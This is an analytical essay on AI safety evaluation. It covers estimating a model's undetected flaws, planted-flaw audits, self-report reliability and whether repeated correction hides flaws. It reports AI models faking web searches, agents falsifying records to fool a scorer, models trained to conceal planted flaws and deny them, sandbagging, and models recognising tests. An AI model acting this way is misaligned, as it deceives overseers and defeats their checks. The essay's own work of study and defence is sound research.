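GPT-6.2 resembles Google's training run in showing less visible misbehaviour and less disclosure, but the cause is harder to identify because it differs from GPT-6 in many ways. Google compared two similar runs that differed in whether the penalty reached the reasoning. Training against improper actions may have made OpenAI's models less likely to mention obstacles, or the omissions may have come from something unrelated, such as a reward for work that looks finished. OpenAI could find out by training two copies of the same model, one with the correction for improper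 actions and one without, and giving both the obstacle tests.

OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, rather than by retraining the model. This protects people who use the model through Codex, but the underlying disposition remains and could still appear wherever those instructions are absent. A list of flaws would therefore show this one as closed for Codex but open for other products.

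The most recent comparison is more encouraging. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If that holds up in use, people can rely more on these models' work. But to attribute the improvement to a particular correction, researchers would still need to compare each model with the same model without that correction.

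## Tests of whether a language model's unseen flaws can be estimated

Retraining experiments measure flaws that researchers already know about. Researchers can check an estimate of the flaws they have missed only if someone eventually learns the right answer. They can forecast how often a model will misbehave and compare the forecast with its behavior after release, or plant a flaw in a model and see whether auditors find it.

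### Forecasts from near-failures

Passing a test seldom shows how close an ordinary program came to failing. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a prompt that produced a harmless answer may still have had a small chance of producing a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures that chance for each test prompt, then uses the largest values to forecast how risky the worst prompt will be when people send the model many more prompts.

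Let p be the probability that the model misbehaves in response to a given prompt. Researchers can calculate p exactly for one particular harmful sentence, or estimate it by sampling many answers. Jones and colleagues convert p to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p does. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, a common result in the statistics of extreme values implies that, for the highest scores,

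ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to rarer prompts.

When p is written as a power of ten, the line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same fraction. For example, if the riskiest prompt in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast assumes that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase.

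| Number of prompts | Chance of misbehaviour on the riskiest prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest p among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth for 86% of the misuse cases. Across all the test sizes and models they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

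The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten. Since 72% of them were off by less than one power of ten, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. However, most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average difference between the forecast and true probabilities was less than two percentage points.

They also forecast how often a model would choose a misaligned option, such as avoiding a shutdown, in multiple-choice questions when developers gave it different roles. For questions where no role in the test set had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, the forecast of that choice's highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average.

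Measuring near-failures avoids part of Kaur's limit on clean tests, because even a harmless answer helps show how likely a harmful one was. But the developers have to name the misbehaviour before they can score it, so the method estimates how bad a known kind of flaw could get and doesn't count unknown ones. It also assumes that the test prompts come from the same mixture as the prompts people will send later.

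### When the test set lacks a kind of prompt

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They selected prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the highest probability among 2,050 prompts was about 60 times the forecast made from 250 others.

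They split the forecast error into three main parts:

error ≈ T + C − G.

T is chance variation, which has the same distribution for every model apart from its scale. C depends on whether the true scores bend away from the straight line, and it can make the forecast too high or too low. G is zero or positive, so it can only make the forecast too low. G is positive when the test set contains no example of a rare, risky kind of prompt that occurs in use.

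Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 in the example above is of an unusual kind that makes the model misbehave half the time. A test set of 1,000 prompts would contain none of these about 90% of the time, and the forecast for 100,000 prompts would then still be 1.7%. But those 100,000 would include about ten of the unusual prompts, so the true figure would be 50%, about 30 times the forecast.

The test set in this example is a fair random sample, so the error doesn't come from careless testing. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's scores on common prompts are of little use in predicting its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common ones can succeed. Similarly, no one could tell from the reviewers' counts for Link's two documents how many hard defects the reviewers had missed.

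Schwarzer and Niekum therefore kept the method and fine-tuned the model so that its highest scores would follow the line more closely. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords not used in training.

A model can also become easier to forecast by becoming worse. In one run without the usual safeguard against this, the squared error of the forecast fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. With the safeguard, that probability fell sharply.

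Training against a score can also move the misbehaviour somewhere the score doesn't cover. The score in the password game covered only the first token of the reply, roughly its first word, so Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. Before training, the model leaked the password in 388 of them, including 170 after the first token. After training, it leaked none. For the kinds of attack used in training, this is good evidence that the leaks didn't just move later in the reply, but Schwarzer and Niekum didn't test the forecast on other kinds of attack.

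### Rehearsing a release with real conversations

Developers are less likely to miss a kind of prompt if they test on what people actually send. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. They use an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and other models to count the known kinds. After release, they repeat the count on real traffic and compare it with their forecast.

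They tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. For categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that caused trouble before, cover only some of the categories. In those categories, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual tests were right 54% of the time.

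Predicting the size of the rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. The simulation was closer than that assumption for eight of the eleven categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less. A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so the simulation is still useful as a warning.

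The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

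Tests built from real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from each conventional test, but only 5.4% of those from real use and a similar share of the simulated conversations. When the simulation finds no flaws, the model is therefore less likely to have noticed that it was being tested.

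The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour comes closest to estimating unseen flaws. In a retrospective trial, it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it to ChatGPT traffic. This was the only significant new misalignment OpenAI knew of in that traffic over the period, so the trial tested the audit on only one fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of cases, and an audit of real conversations found none. Both the prediction and the audit of real conversations would have missed any kind of misbehaviour that neither audit could recognise.

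Sample size also limits the method. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it.

### Searches for planted flaws

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit biases in the automated judge that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the flaw. With so few teams, the result is consistent with a detection probability anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

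In another exercise that year, one team trained models to sandbag (perform badly on purpose), and another team tried to identify them. *Introspection Adapters* reports that none of the ten detection methods reliably identified these models.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the search many times. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They used different training methods to plant each behaviour in four models, which gave 56 models, and trained all of them not to confess. The agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its flaw. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

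The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one additional tool.

| Additional tool | How it works | Runs that found the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion | The model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The model has to continue an answer that somebody else began | 51.6% |
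| Petri transcripts | Another AI auditor supplies its earlier conversations with the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Researchers adjust the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The first three additional tools worked this well only when a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts for them. When the agent wrote its own prompts, all three did about as well as ordinary chat.

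Some tools made the agent worse at finding flaws. Honesty steering led models to report misalignment they did not have, and the agent followed the false leads. Agents that read the Petri transcripts asked the model only about a third as many questions of their own. They found the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with ordinary chat, but they found the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37, compared with 60 with ordinary chat.

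Whether an agent finds a particular flaw can also depend on which tool it uses. In one set of models, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 15 of 16 with text completion. A low detection probability may therefore result from the search method as much as from the flaw itself.

These success rates are too high in one respect, since a real auditor with ten guesses would not know which of them was right. They are also too low in that an agent was counted as failing if it found one of the original model's own flaws instead of the planted one.

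### Whether planted flaws can stand in for natural ones

The seeding formula works only if planted flaws are as hard to find as natural ones. AuditBench shows how much the formula's estimate depends on how researchers plant the flaws.

Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The easiest models had learned them from documents describing the behaviour, while the hardest had learned them from example conversations and then received stronger training against confession. If auditors had found ten natural flaws in a model, the first rate would imply that about nine or ten remain, and the second would imply 35.

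Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of it, and researchers can often read that change from the model's internal activity. A flaw that emerged gradually from a large and varied body of training might leave no such trace.

But planting a flaw carelessly can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared two models that each showed a planted quirk in 71% of cases. One could no longer hold an ordinary conversation and kept repeating itself. A tool that reads a model's intermediate predictions from its inner layers found fewer words related to the quirk in this damaged model.

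They then retrained 80 models from an existing collection, using a gentler method to plant the same hidden decision rules. This tool tended to improve most at revealing the rule in the models that regained the most general ability. In a second collection of 19 models, the tool again did better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge. Most earlier studies of planted flaws had not checked for this loss of general ability, so their recovery rates could be too high or too low.

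*Introspection Adapters* reports an experiment closer to natural flaws. When the researchers planted two behaviours after training their self-description add-on, 22% and 26% of the model's answers described them. When the behaviours were already present in the original model, the rates fell to 8% and 10%.

An auditor who asked only one question would therefore find a flaw of the second sort less than half as often as one of the first. A seeding estimate based on the first sort would then be far too low. Asking many questions would narrow the gap if the answers were independent. The experiment covered only two behaviours, and researchers had planted those too.

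### How often self-reports are wrong

Self-reports can leave out a real flaw or describe one that doesn't exist. Both errors depend heavily on the flaw and on the model.

The most accurate reports are about things the model has just read. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 an objective in its instructions, such as getting a user's email address, and told it to keep the objective secret. When they asked about it, the model always denied having one. They then trained the model to admit factual errors, using only 770 short examples.

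After this training, the model admitted nearly every secret objective and made false admissions in at most 1% of cases. Its F1 score, which combines the share of objectives admitted with the share of admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98, which implies that it missed at most about 4% of the objectives. Getting the model to describe the objective was harder, and the questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

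Li and colleagues warn that the result may not carry over to objectives a model acquires through training, which it may be unable to describe. In one experiment that supports this caution, they trained the model to admit errors in answers it wrongly believed were correct, and most of the improvement disappeared. The training seems to make a model report what it believes, which helps only if the model has noticed the flaw.

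OpenAI tested whether confessions stay honest when the main training goes wrong. It trained a model with a weak automated judge, and the model learned to fool the judge with its answers. Its confessions became more accurate over the same training, until they reported nearly all of its violations. The same judge scored the confessions, but telling the truth was apparently the easier way to earn a high score on them.

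Results for flaws that come from training are much less even. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested introspection adapters on eight retrained models. They asked each model 100 questions, collected five answers to each, and counted a question as successful if any answer correctly described the trained behaviour. Every question succeeded for a model that inserted French phrases into English replies, but none succeeded for a model that switched to French entirely.

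When the adapter missed a behaviour, the model could describe one it didn't have instead of denying that it had any. At least 99% of the answers from the model that switched to French did this. When Kutsyk and Zieliński changed only the settings used to plant the French phrases, the adapter went from near-perfect success to almost none.

Their own method builds a separate reporter for each model. It compares the model's internal activity on its training data with its activity on neutral text, and trains the reporter to keep the difference active while the model describes itself. The average success rate was 66%, compared with 39% for introspection adapters, and the share of answers that described an invented behaviour fell from 59% to 29%. The method needs the data that produced the flaw, so it suits a model retrained for one purpose. It is less clear how to apply the method to a general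 model whose developers don't know which data to suspect.

They also followed one model as it learned to switch to French. At most 8% of the questions produced a correct report until the model had largely acquired the habit, and more than half did soon afterwards. If the same pattern holds as a flaw shrinks, a correction that only weakens the flaw might stop the correct reports while the behaviour continues, but the experiment only followed a growing flaw.

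Models can also admit to flaws that nobody planted in them. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked the original Llama-3.3-70B about four behaviours that researchers had planted in other copies of it. The model admitted to each behaviour on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of the Llama admissions may be true, because one of the behaviours is inventing citations, which a language model can do without special training.

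Other confessions are less likely to be true. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model that had no planted flaw but still confessed to specific, misaligned-sounding goals. Most of the details followed from the wording of the question. Among the 14 models with planted quirks, confession rates varied greatly with the quirk and the question.

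False admissions can far outnumber true ones even when the false-admission rate is moderate. Suppose developers ask a model about 100 possible flaws, of which it has five. If it admits to 60% of the flaws it has and 20% of those it doesn't, they will get three true admissions and 19 false ones. Lowering the false-admission rate to 2.5% would reduce the false admissions to about two.

False reports also distort estimates of how many flaws remain. Suppose a long series of searches has found eight flaws once each and four flaws twice each. Chao's formula then implies that at least eight remain undiscovered. If the developers also count ten false reports that each appeared once, the estimate rises to about 40. False reports that keep recurring lower the estimate, because they make the search look more thorough than it was.

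A list of the behaviours a model reports may not reveal what they have in common. *Introspection Adapters* tested its add-on on a copy of the model from Marks and colleagues' exercise, which exploited its judge in 52 different ways. The model reported 16 of them with the add-on and two without it. It never reported the aim behind all 52, which was to please the judge. An analyst could therefore count 36 missed flaws, one for each unreported behaviour, or a single missed flaw, the shared aim.

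*Split Personality Training* (2026) instead gives the reporting to a separate persona, an honest reviewer trained as an add-on. Developers switch the add-on off while the model does its normal work, so the training cannot change the model's ordinary behaviour. Kutsyk and Zieliński say that this method detected 96% of cases on the same kind of judge-exploiting model. However, the reviewer's final verdict is only a pass or a fail, which is easier to produce than a list of 52 behaviours.

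## Whether repeated correction leaves the flaws that cannot be reported

After several rounds of correction, most of the flaws left in a model might be ones that it does not report. This could happen through filtering, conversion or adaptation. In filtering, developers find and fix the easily reported flaws first, so most of the remaining ones are hard to report. In conversion, a fix stops a flaw from showing up without removing it. In adaptation, the model anticipates detection and changes its behaviour or its answers accordingly.

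Filtering, conversion and adaptation all shorten the list of newly found flaws, but only filtering does so by removing flaws. Conversion leaves the flaw in place, and adaptation can hide flaws that nobody has tried to fix.

### Filtering

Suppose a model has 100 flaws, of which 90 are easy to find and 10 are hard. In each round, developers have a 0.5 chance of finding each easy flaw and a 0.05 chance of finding each hard one. Every fix works and adds no new flaws.

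| Round | Expected finds | Easy flaws left | Hard flaws left | Hard share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 45.5 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 17% |
| 2 | 23.0 | 22.5 | 9.0 | 29% |
| 3 | 11.7 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 43% |
| 4 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 59% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 73% |

About 10.5 flaws remain, and nearly three quarters of them are hard to find. The number found roughly halves each round, so a developer who expected this to continue would predict only about three more finds.

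Filtering cut the total number of flaws by almost 90% and the number of hard flaws from 10 to 7.7. The hard flaws' share rose only because the easy flaws disappeared faster.

If the ten hard flaws were unreportable, all ten would remain, and the five rounds would find an average of 45.0, 22.5, 11.3, 5.6 and 2.8 flaws. Chance variation would hide the difference between the two models. Another five rounds would find an average of 4.5 flaws in the first model and 2.7 in the second, and that difference is still too small to tell the models apart.

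In software, filtering is less worrying than it appears from these shares, because a defect that realistic tests seldom trigger will seldom cause a failure in similar use. The same reasoning does not apply to self-report, because a model may act on a flaw constantly and still be unable to describe it, as with the retrained model that answered in French but did not report doing so.

### The pesticide paradox

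Boris Beizer called the software version of this problem the pesticide paradox. He wrote in *Software Testing Techniques* that every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs" that the method does not work against (quoted in textarcana, 2011, *Boris Beizer on why test suites wear out*).

Beizer argues that tests wear out because programmers learn which mistakes the tests catch and change their habits to avoid them, in addition to the effect of filtering. Better feedback makes this happen sooner. The software improves, but developers use the improvement to build something more complicated, which brings new bugs. AI developers could make the same trade if they gave a model more freedom because it tested well.

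Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, give a mathematical account of filtering. If bug i affects a share Eᵢ of random tests, it survives t tests with probability e^(−Eᵢt). In a large program whose bugs have a wide range of Eᵢ, adding these up gives an overall failure rate of about

k/t,

where k is a constant. Halving the failure rate therefore takes twice as many tests in total. Each doubling removes about 0.7k bugs. If k is 10, programmers remove about seven bugs between the 1,000th test and the 2,000th, and another seven between the 2,000th and the 4,000th.

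Brady and colleagues also show that debugging removes the smallest number of bugs consistent with the tests. They call this a version of Murphy's law, since the remaining bugs may cause failures when people start using the program differently. In their experience, a team of testers soon reaches diminishing returns, but a new tester who takes over the same program often finds important bugs quickly.

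This result assumes that programmers correct the bug behind each failure and nothing else. Retraining a model may also remove flaws that no test has revealed, or it may stop the failure without removing the flaw behind it. Much of the disagreement about repeated correction is over which of these is more common.

### Conversion

Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, illustrates conversion with a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers remove the messages, and the program starts to fail silently. Customers are no better off, and nobody can fix the problems because nobody sees them.

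Wentworth argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely, has the same effect. It fixes some real problems at first, but people systematically overlook certain mistakes, so training also favours those mistakes. This can happen even if the model is neither capable nor deceptive. One of the failures Wentworth considers most likely is that a developer sees warning signs, trains them away without addressing their cause, and ends up with problems that are harder to notice.

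To see how conversion differs from filtering, suppose that each fix in the example has a 10% chance of hiding the flaw instead of removing it. The expected number of finds is the same as in the table, because a hidden flaw never turns up again. After five rounds, though, about 89 fixes have hidden nine flaws, so between 19 and 20 flaws remain instead of 10.5. The number that are hard or impossible to find has risen from 10 to almost 17. That number rises whenever fixes hide more than about 2.5% of the flaws they target.

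The total has still fallen by about 80%, so whether the fixes were worthwhile depends on how much worse a hidden flaw is than a visible one. If a fix hides a flaw with probability h, and a hidden flaw does w times as much harm as a visible one, the fix reduces expected harm when

hw < 1.

At h = 10%, fixing is better than doing nothing unless a hidden flaw is more than ten times as harmful as a visible one. Fixing therefore seems safe for a habit of flattering users, but it is a poor choice for a flaw so serious that developers would have cancelled the release had they still been able to see it.

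Wentworth also describes problems that stay unreported because nobody asks about them. Suppose a model designs a cheap fusion generator that someone could easily turn into a bomb. The model would say so if asked, but the user never thinks to ask. More rounds of the same questions would not reveal the danger. Other problems take too long to appear, as the harm from leaded petrol did.

### Rejecting a model or training it to pass

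Developers might avoid conversion by using a test only to reject models, without training on the result. Suppose, as in an example from the alignment literature, that 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones would pass. If developers discard each model that fails and start again with another method, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned, compared with 10% for an untested model.

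If they instead train a failing model until it passes, the example puts the chance of alignment at about 10%, the same as without a test, because a small change can make a misaligned model pass without aligning it. Unlike the 50%, which follows from Bayes' rule, the 10% is a judgement about what training would do.

A more general calculation shows what that judgement assumes. Of the 100 models, 81 are misaligned and fail. If training makes a share g of these truly aligned and merely teaches the others to pass, the chance that a passing model is aligned is

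0.10 + 0.81g.

The example assumes that g is close to zero. Training does as well as discarding failed models if g is about 49%, and better if g is higher. Training also takes less work, since developers who discard failures would need between five and six attempts, on average, to get a model that passes.

The 50% figure has its own weakness, because it assumes that each training method works or fails independently of the others. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that half of the methods work and an 80% chance that none do. On average, 10% of methods still work, but the first model to pass now has only an 18% chance of being aligned, because if no method works, every model that passes is misaligned.

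Discarding also becomes a slow form of training if developers use each test result to choose the next method. This may be why the later stages of the automated search for a deception fix, described earlier, raised the test score but not the audit score.

Selection can favour deceptive traits even when nobody trains on the test. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates this without language models. Each simulated model has a set of beliefs. Each belief has separate effects on the test score and on the world, and it counts as deceptive if it raises the score but does harm. Models with higher scores leave more copies in the next generation.

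When a belief's score was unrelated to its effect on the world, the share of deceptive beliefs rose from 25% to 34.7%. Selection removed beliefs that scored badly, whether or not they did harm, so a larger share of the remaining harmful beliefs scored well. The beliefs did not become more harmful overall, since their average effect on the world stayed close to zero. When the score matched the effect on the world perfectly, no deceptive beliefs survived.

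In another version, a cluster of mostly deceptive beliefs supplied 10% of the total, and deceptive beliefs made up 31.8% at the end. The increase was smaller than these figures suggest, because the final figure also counts beliefs from the other clusters that happened to score well and do harm. The share at the start was therefore above 10%.

Eicher then compared remedies. Making the test score track real effects more closely over time cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs worsened the average effect on the world. Using both remedies, along with random changes to beliefs between generations, cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points without a detectable loss in test scores. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The simulation also leaves out adaptation,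 because the simulated models never reason about the test.

### Adaptation

When a model recognises tests, many flaws can become harder to find at the same time, including ones that developers have never tried to correct. Suppose the model in the filtering example begins to recognise tests after the second round, which halves the chance of finding each flaw. The third round then finds about six flaws instead of 12. Since the second round found 23, the Goel-Okumoto formula would imply that only two remain, when about 26 do.

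This can happen without general hostility to people. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, investigated a security test at OpenAI in July 2026 in which AI agents had cheated. Some of the agents worked out that the automated scorer might check how they had obtained their answers. METR identified 96 agents that had falsified records of their actions. These agents were trying to fool the scorer and took few steps to hide from people, so they had adapted to detection by the scorer much more than to detection by people.

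### Flaws that do not exist yet in practice

A model may also fail to report a flaw because the flaw has not affected anything yet. Some alignment researchers compare AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm ten years later. The builders can find and fix every leak that appears on the lake, but the lake test can't show them how rusted bolts will behave in ocean waves.

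Developers similarly test a model while it has little control over its surroundings and has learned little from its own work. Some flaws might matter only after the model has run large research projects, thought at length about its aims and helped to redesign itself. Asking the model about them would not help much, since it too would be guessing how it will behave later. On this view, correction soon removes every flaw developers can detect, then stalls well before the model is safe.

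Shipbuilders can work around the problem by estimating the force of the largest waves, and by soaking bolts in warm seawater so that they rust quickly and then testing their strength. This works because engineers understand waves and rust. The researchers who make the comparison think nobody understands a model's goals well enough to design an equivalent test.

They may be too pessimistic about self-report if the change is gradual. A model whose aims were beginning to drift might notice and tell its developers while it still wanted to be corrected. If the change were quick, or if the model preferred its new aims as soon as it noticed them, the developers would get no such warning.

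### Arguments for continuing to correct

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (Harms, 2025) asks whether repeated correction is certain to fail or only likely to. It describes a hypothetical AI about as capable as a very intelligent person and trained to be corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction or shutdown. The training is imperfect, but the AI reasons in readable text, specialists study its internal workings, and other staff set traps to catch misbehaviour.

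Harms expects such a model to search its own mind for problems and report them. Detection probabilities would then rise as correction continued, whereas adaptation would lower them. Wentworth replies that training can reward only text that looks like the result of such a search. Faking the search may be easier than doing it, and people would have difficulty telling the two apart.

Harms answers with the example of an algebra student. Solving one equation proves little, because the student might be cheating or reading the teacher's face. A student who solves harder problems with the teacher out of the room, and can explain the principles, probably does understand algebra. Harms acknowledges that these tests show what the student can do but not why they do it. A misaligned model might accept correction during tests for reasons that no longer apply afterwards.

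Even so, Harms puts the chance of success at only about 11% and considers the attempt reckless. Harms gets this figure by multiplying the chances of avoiding disaster from three dangers: 75% for a sudden jump in capability, 50% for deception and 30% for confusion about what corrigibility means. This assumes that the dangers are independent. If developers careful enough to avoid one were also likely to avoid the others, the chance could be as high as 30%. Harms and Wentworth both expect failure but disagree about whether anyone can be sure of it.

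Decker, in *AI Alignment is the Default*, is much more optimistic and compares alignment to aviation safety. Engineers have no grand theory of why aircraft crash. When metal fatigue causes an accident, regulators require inspections for it, and engineers also test for problems before they cause accidents. Decker expects the same approach to work for AI and sees no fundamental difference between training a model to write code and training it not to kill people.

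The comparison with aviation works for flaws that cause visible, survivable failures. Bishop's argument about aircraft software relied on the same condition. But inspection does not change how metal fatigues, so aviation offers no experience with flaws that adapt to being inspected. A commenter on Decker's post adds that when a model learns to behave well, developers cannot tell whether its goals have changed or it has only learned what they expect. Decker suggests using AIs to monitor other AIs, which would help only if the monitors could detect this difference and did not share the flaw.

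Other critics object to Wentworth's division between worlds where repeated correction works and worlds where it fails. A method that fixes some problems and hides others might still make a dangerous model acceptable. In the filtering example, five rounds reduce 100 flaws to about 10.5. That would be enough if the model were safe with 15 flaws, but not if a single flaw could cause a catastrophe.

Defenders of the division answer that companies already correct visible problems for commercial reasons, so extra research on correction methods would matter only if ordinary correction fell just short of what safety requires. They consider this unlikely. The critics reply that research can also improve the methods, for example by finding failures earlier, and that nobody knows what safety requires well enough to rule out such a shortfall.

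There is also a case for deliberately training on some signs of misalignment. Developers cannot avoid training on imperfect signals, because even rewarding answers that look good relies on an imperfect signal. Supporters propose training on several different signals and keeping others only for evaluation. When developers detect misbehaviour, they would teach the model the principle it broke instead of just penalising that instance. Some supporters would also limit this training to problems such as careless work and cheating, and would not release a model they had caught scheming.

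A flaw would then have to escape every training signal to survive. Suppose each of three signals misses 20% of the ways a flaw could hide. If the misses are independent, all three signals miss the same way 0.8% of the time. If they all miss the same 20%, the second and third signals add nothing. The evaluation signals have to differ from the training signals for the same reason, and it is hard to check whether they do. Opponents therefore want supporters to show that training on a signal is safe before developers do it.

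### Assumptions about how fixes generalise

These positions differ mainly in what they assume about the effect of a fix outside the situations that prompted it.

| Position | What has to be true of fixes |
|---|---|
| Wentworth's problem-hiding | Training often removes the signs of a flaw and leaves the flaw |
| The ship comparison | Fixes do not reach flaws that appear only under later conditions |
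| Harms | Training on corrigible behaviour also produces some real corrigibility, enough to last while developers improve it |
| Decker | Fixes usually remove the cause, and the remaining flaws become visible before they do irreversible harm |
| Training on several signals | Training produces better behaviour more readily than behaviour that escapes every signal |

The experiments described earlier fit neither extreme. The jailbreak training also helped against an attack it did not cover, but the top-scoring deception fix was much less effective in an independent audit than on its own tests. Google's penalty on written reasoning made shortcuts less visible but no rarer. How well a fix generalises seems to depend on the flaw and the training method, so a single figure such as g = 0 or g = 50% is unlikely to hold for all fixes.

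Developers can partly separate the mechanisms by using a detection channel that played no part in the training. If the fix only filtered flaws, this channel should not detect a flaw they have fixed either. If the fix converted the flaw, the channel may still detect it. Adaptation should lead to worse behaviour when the model has no sign that it is being tested. None of these comparisons would reveal a flaw that every channel misses.

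## Applying the estimates to successive rounds of alignment fixes

Suppose a model has 100 flaws, and its developers look for them through the model's self-reports and an outside audit. For 64 of the flaws, each method has a 50% chance of finding any given one, independently of the other method. Neither method can find the remaining 36, because the model cannot describe them and the auditors have no test that triggers them.

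In the first round, each channel finds 32 flaws on average, with 16 in common. The capture-recapture formula gives a total of 32 × 32 / 16 = 64, which is the number of flaws these channels can find. The developers fix the 48 different flaws on the lists, conclude that 16 remain, and search the new version in the same way.

| Round | Found by each channel | Found by both | Estimated remainder | Actual remainder | Actual remainder if one fix in ten hides its flaw |
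|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 52 | 56.8 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 40 | 46.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 37 | 43.3 |

After three rounds of perfect fixes, the estimated number of remaining flaws is one, but the actual number is 37. Since the start, the estimate has fallen by 98% and the actual number by 63%.

The last column assumes that one fix in ten converts its flaw, in the earlier sense, so that neither channel can find it again. The developers make 63 fixes, so about six flaws become undetectable by either channel, but the estimate is still one.

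The counts are also very small by the end. If exactly four findable flaws remain at the start of the third round, the lists share no flaws about 32% of the time, and the formula then gives no estimate.

### Adding a different kind of search

Suppose the developers analyse the model's internal activity and find 9 of the 36 flaws that the other channels miss, but no others. They now know that their estimate of one remaining flaw was wrong. Fixing the nine leaves 28 flaws if every fix works, or about 35 if one in ten of all fixes, including the earlier ones, only hides its flaw.

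They do not learn how many flaws of this kind there are. The analysis found nine, but the total could be nine, 36 or 900. Its list shares no flaws with the others, so they cannot use overlap to estimate its detection probability.

Putting all three lists into a formula can be misleading. The table shows what happens if the internal analysis runs alongside the other channels in round one or in round three. Chapman's formula compares the nine flaws with the combined list from the other two channels. Chao's formula estimates the minimum number of flaws that all three channels missed.

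| Round | Chapman's total | Actual total | Chao's minimum missed | Actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 489 | 100 | 35 | 43 |
| 3 | 39 | 40 | 40 | 28 |

The analysis finds the same nine of the same 36 flaws in both rounds. Chapman's total drops from 489 to 39 only because the other channels have fewer flaws left to find, so it is close to the true total in round three by coincidence. Chao's estimate is meant to be a minimum, but it exceeds the true total in round three because the formula doesn't allow for channels that specialise.

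Specialised searches cause the same problem in practice. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an attempt to count the citations in a body of mathematics with two programs, one searching by label and the other by name. Authors normally cite in one way or the other, so only 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name. This small overlap inflated the estimated total.

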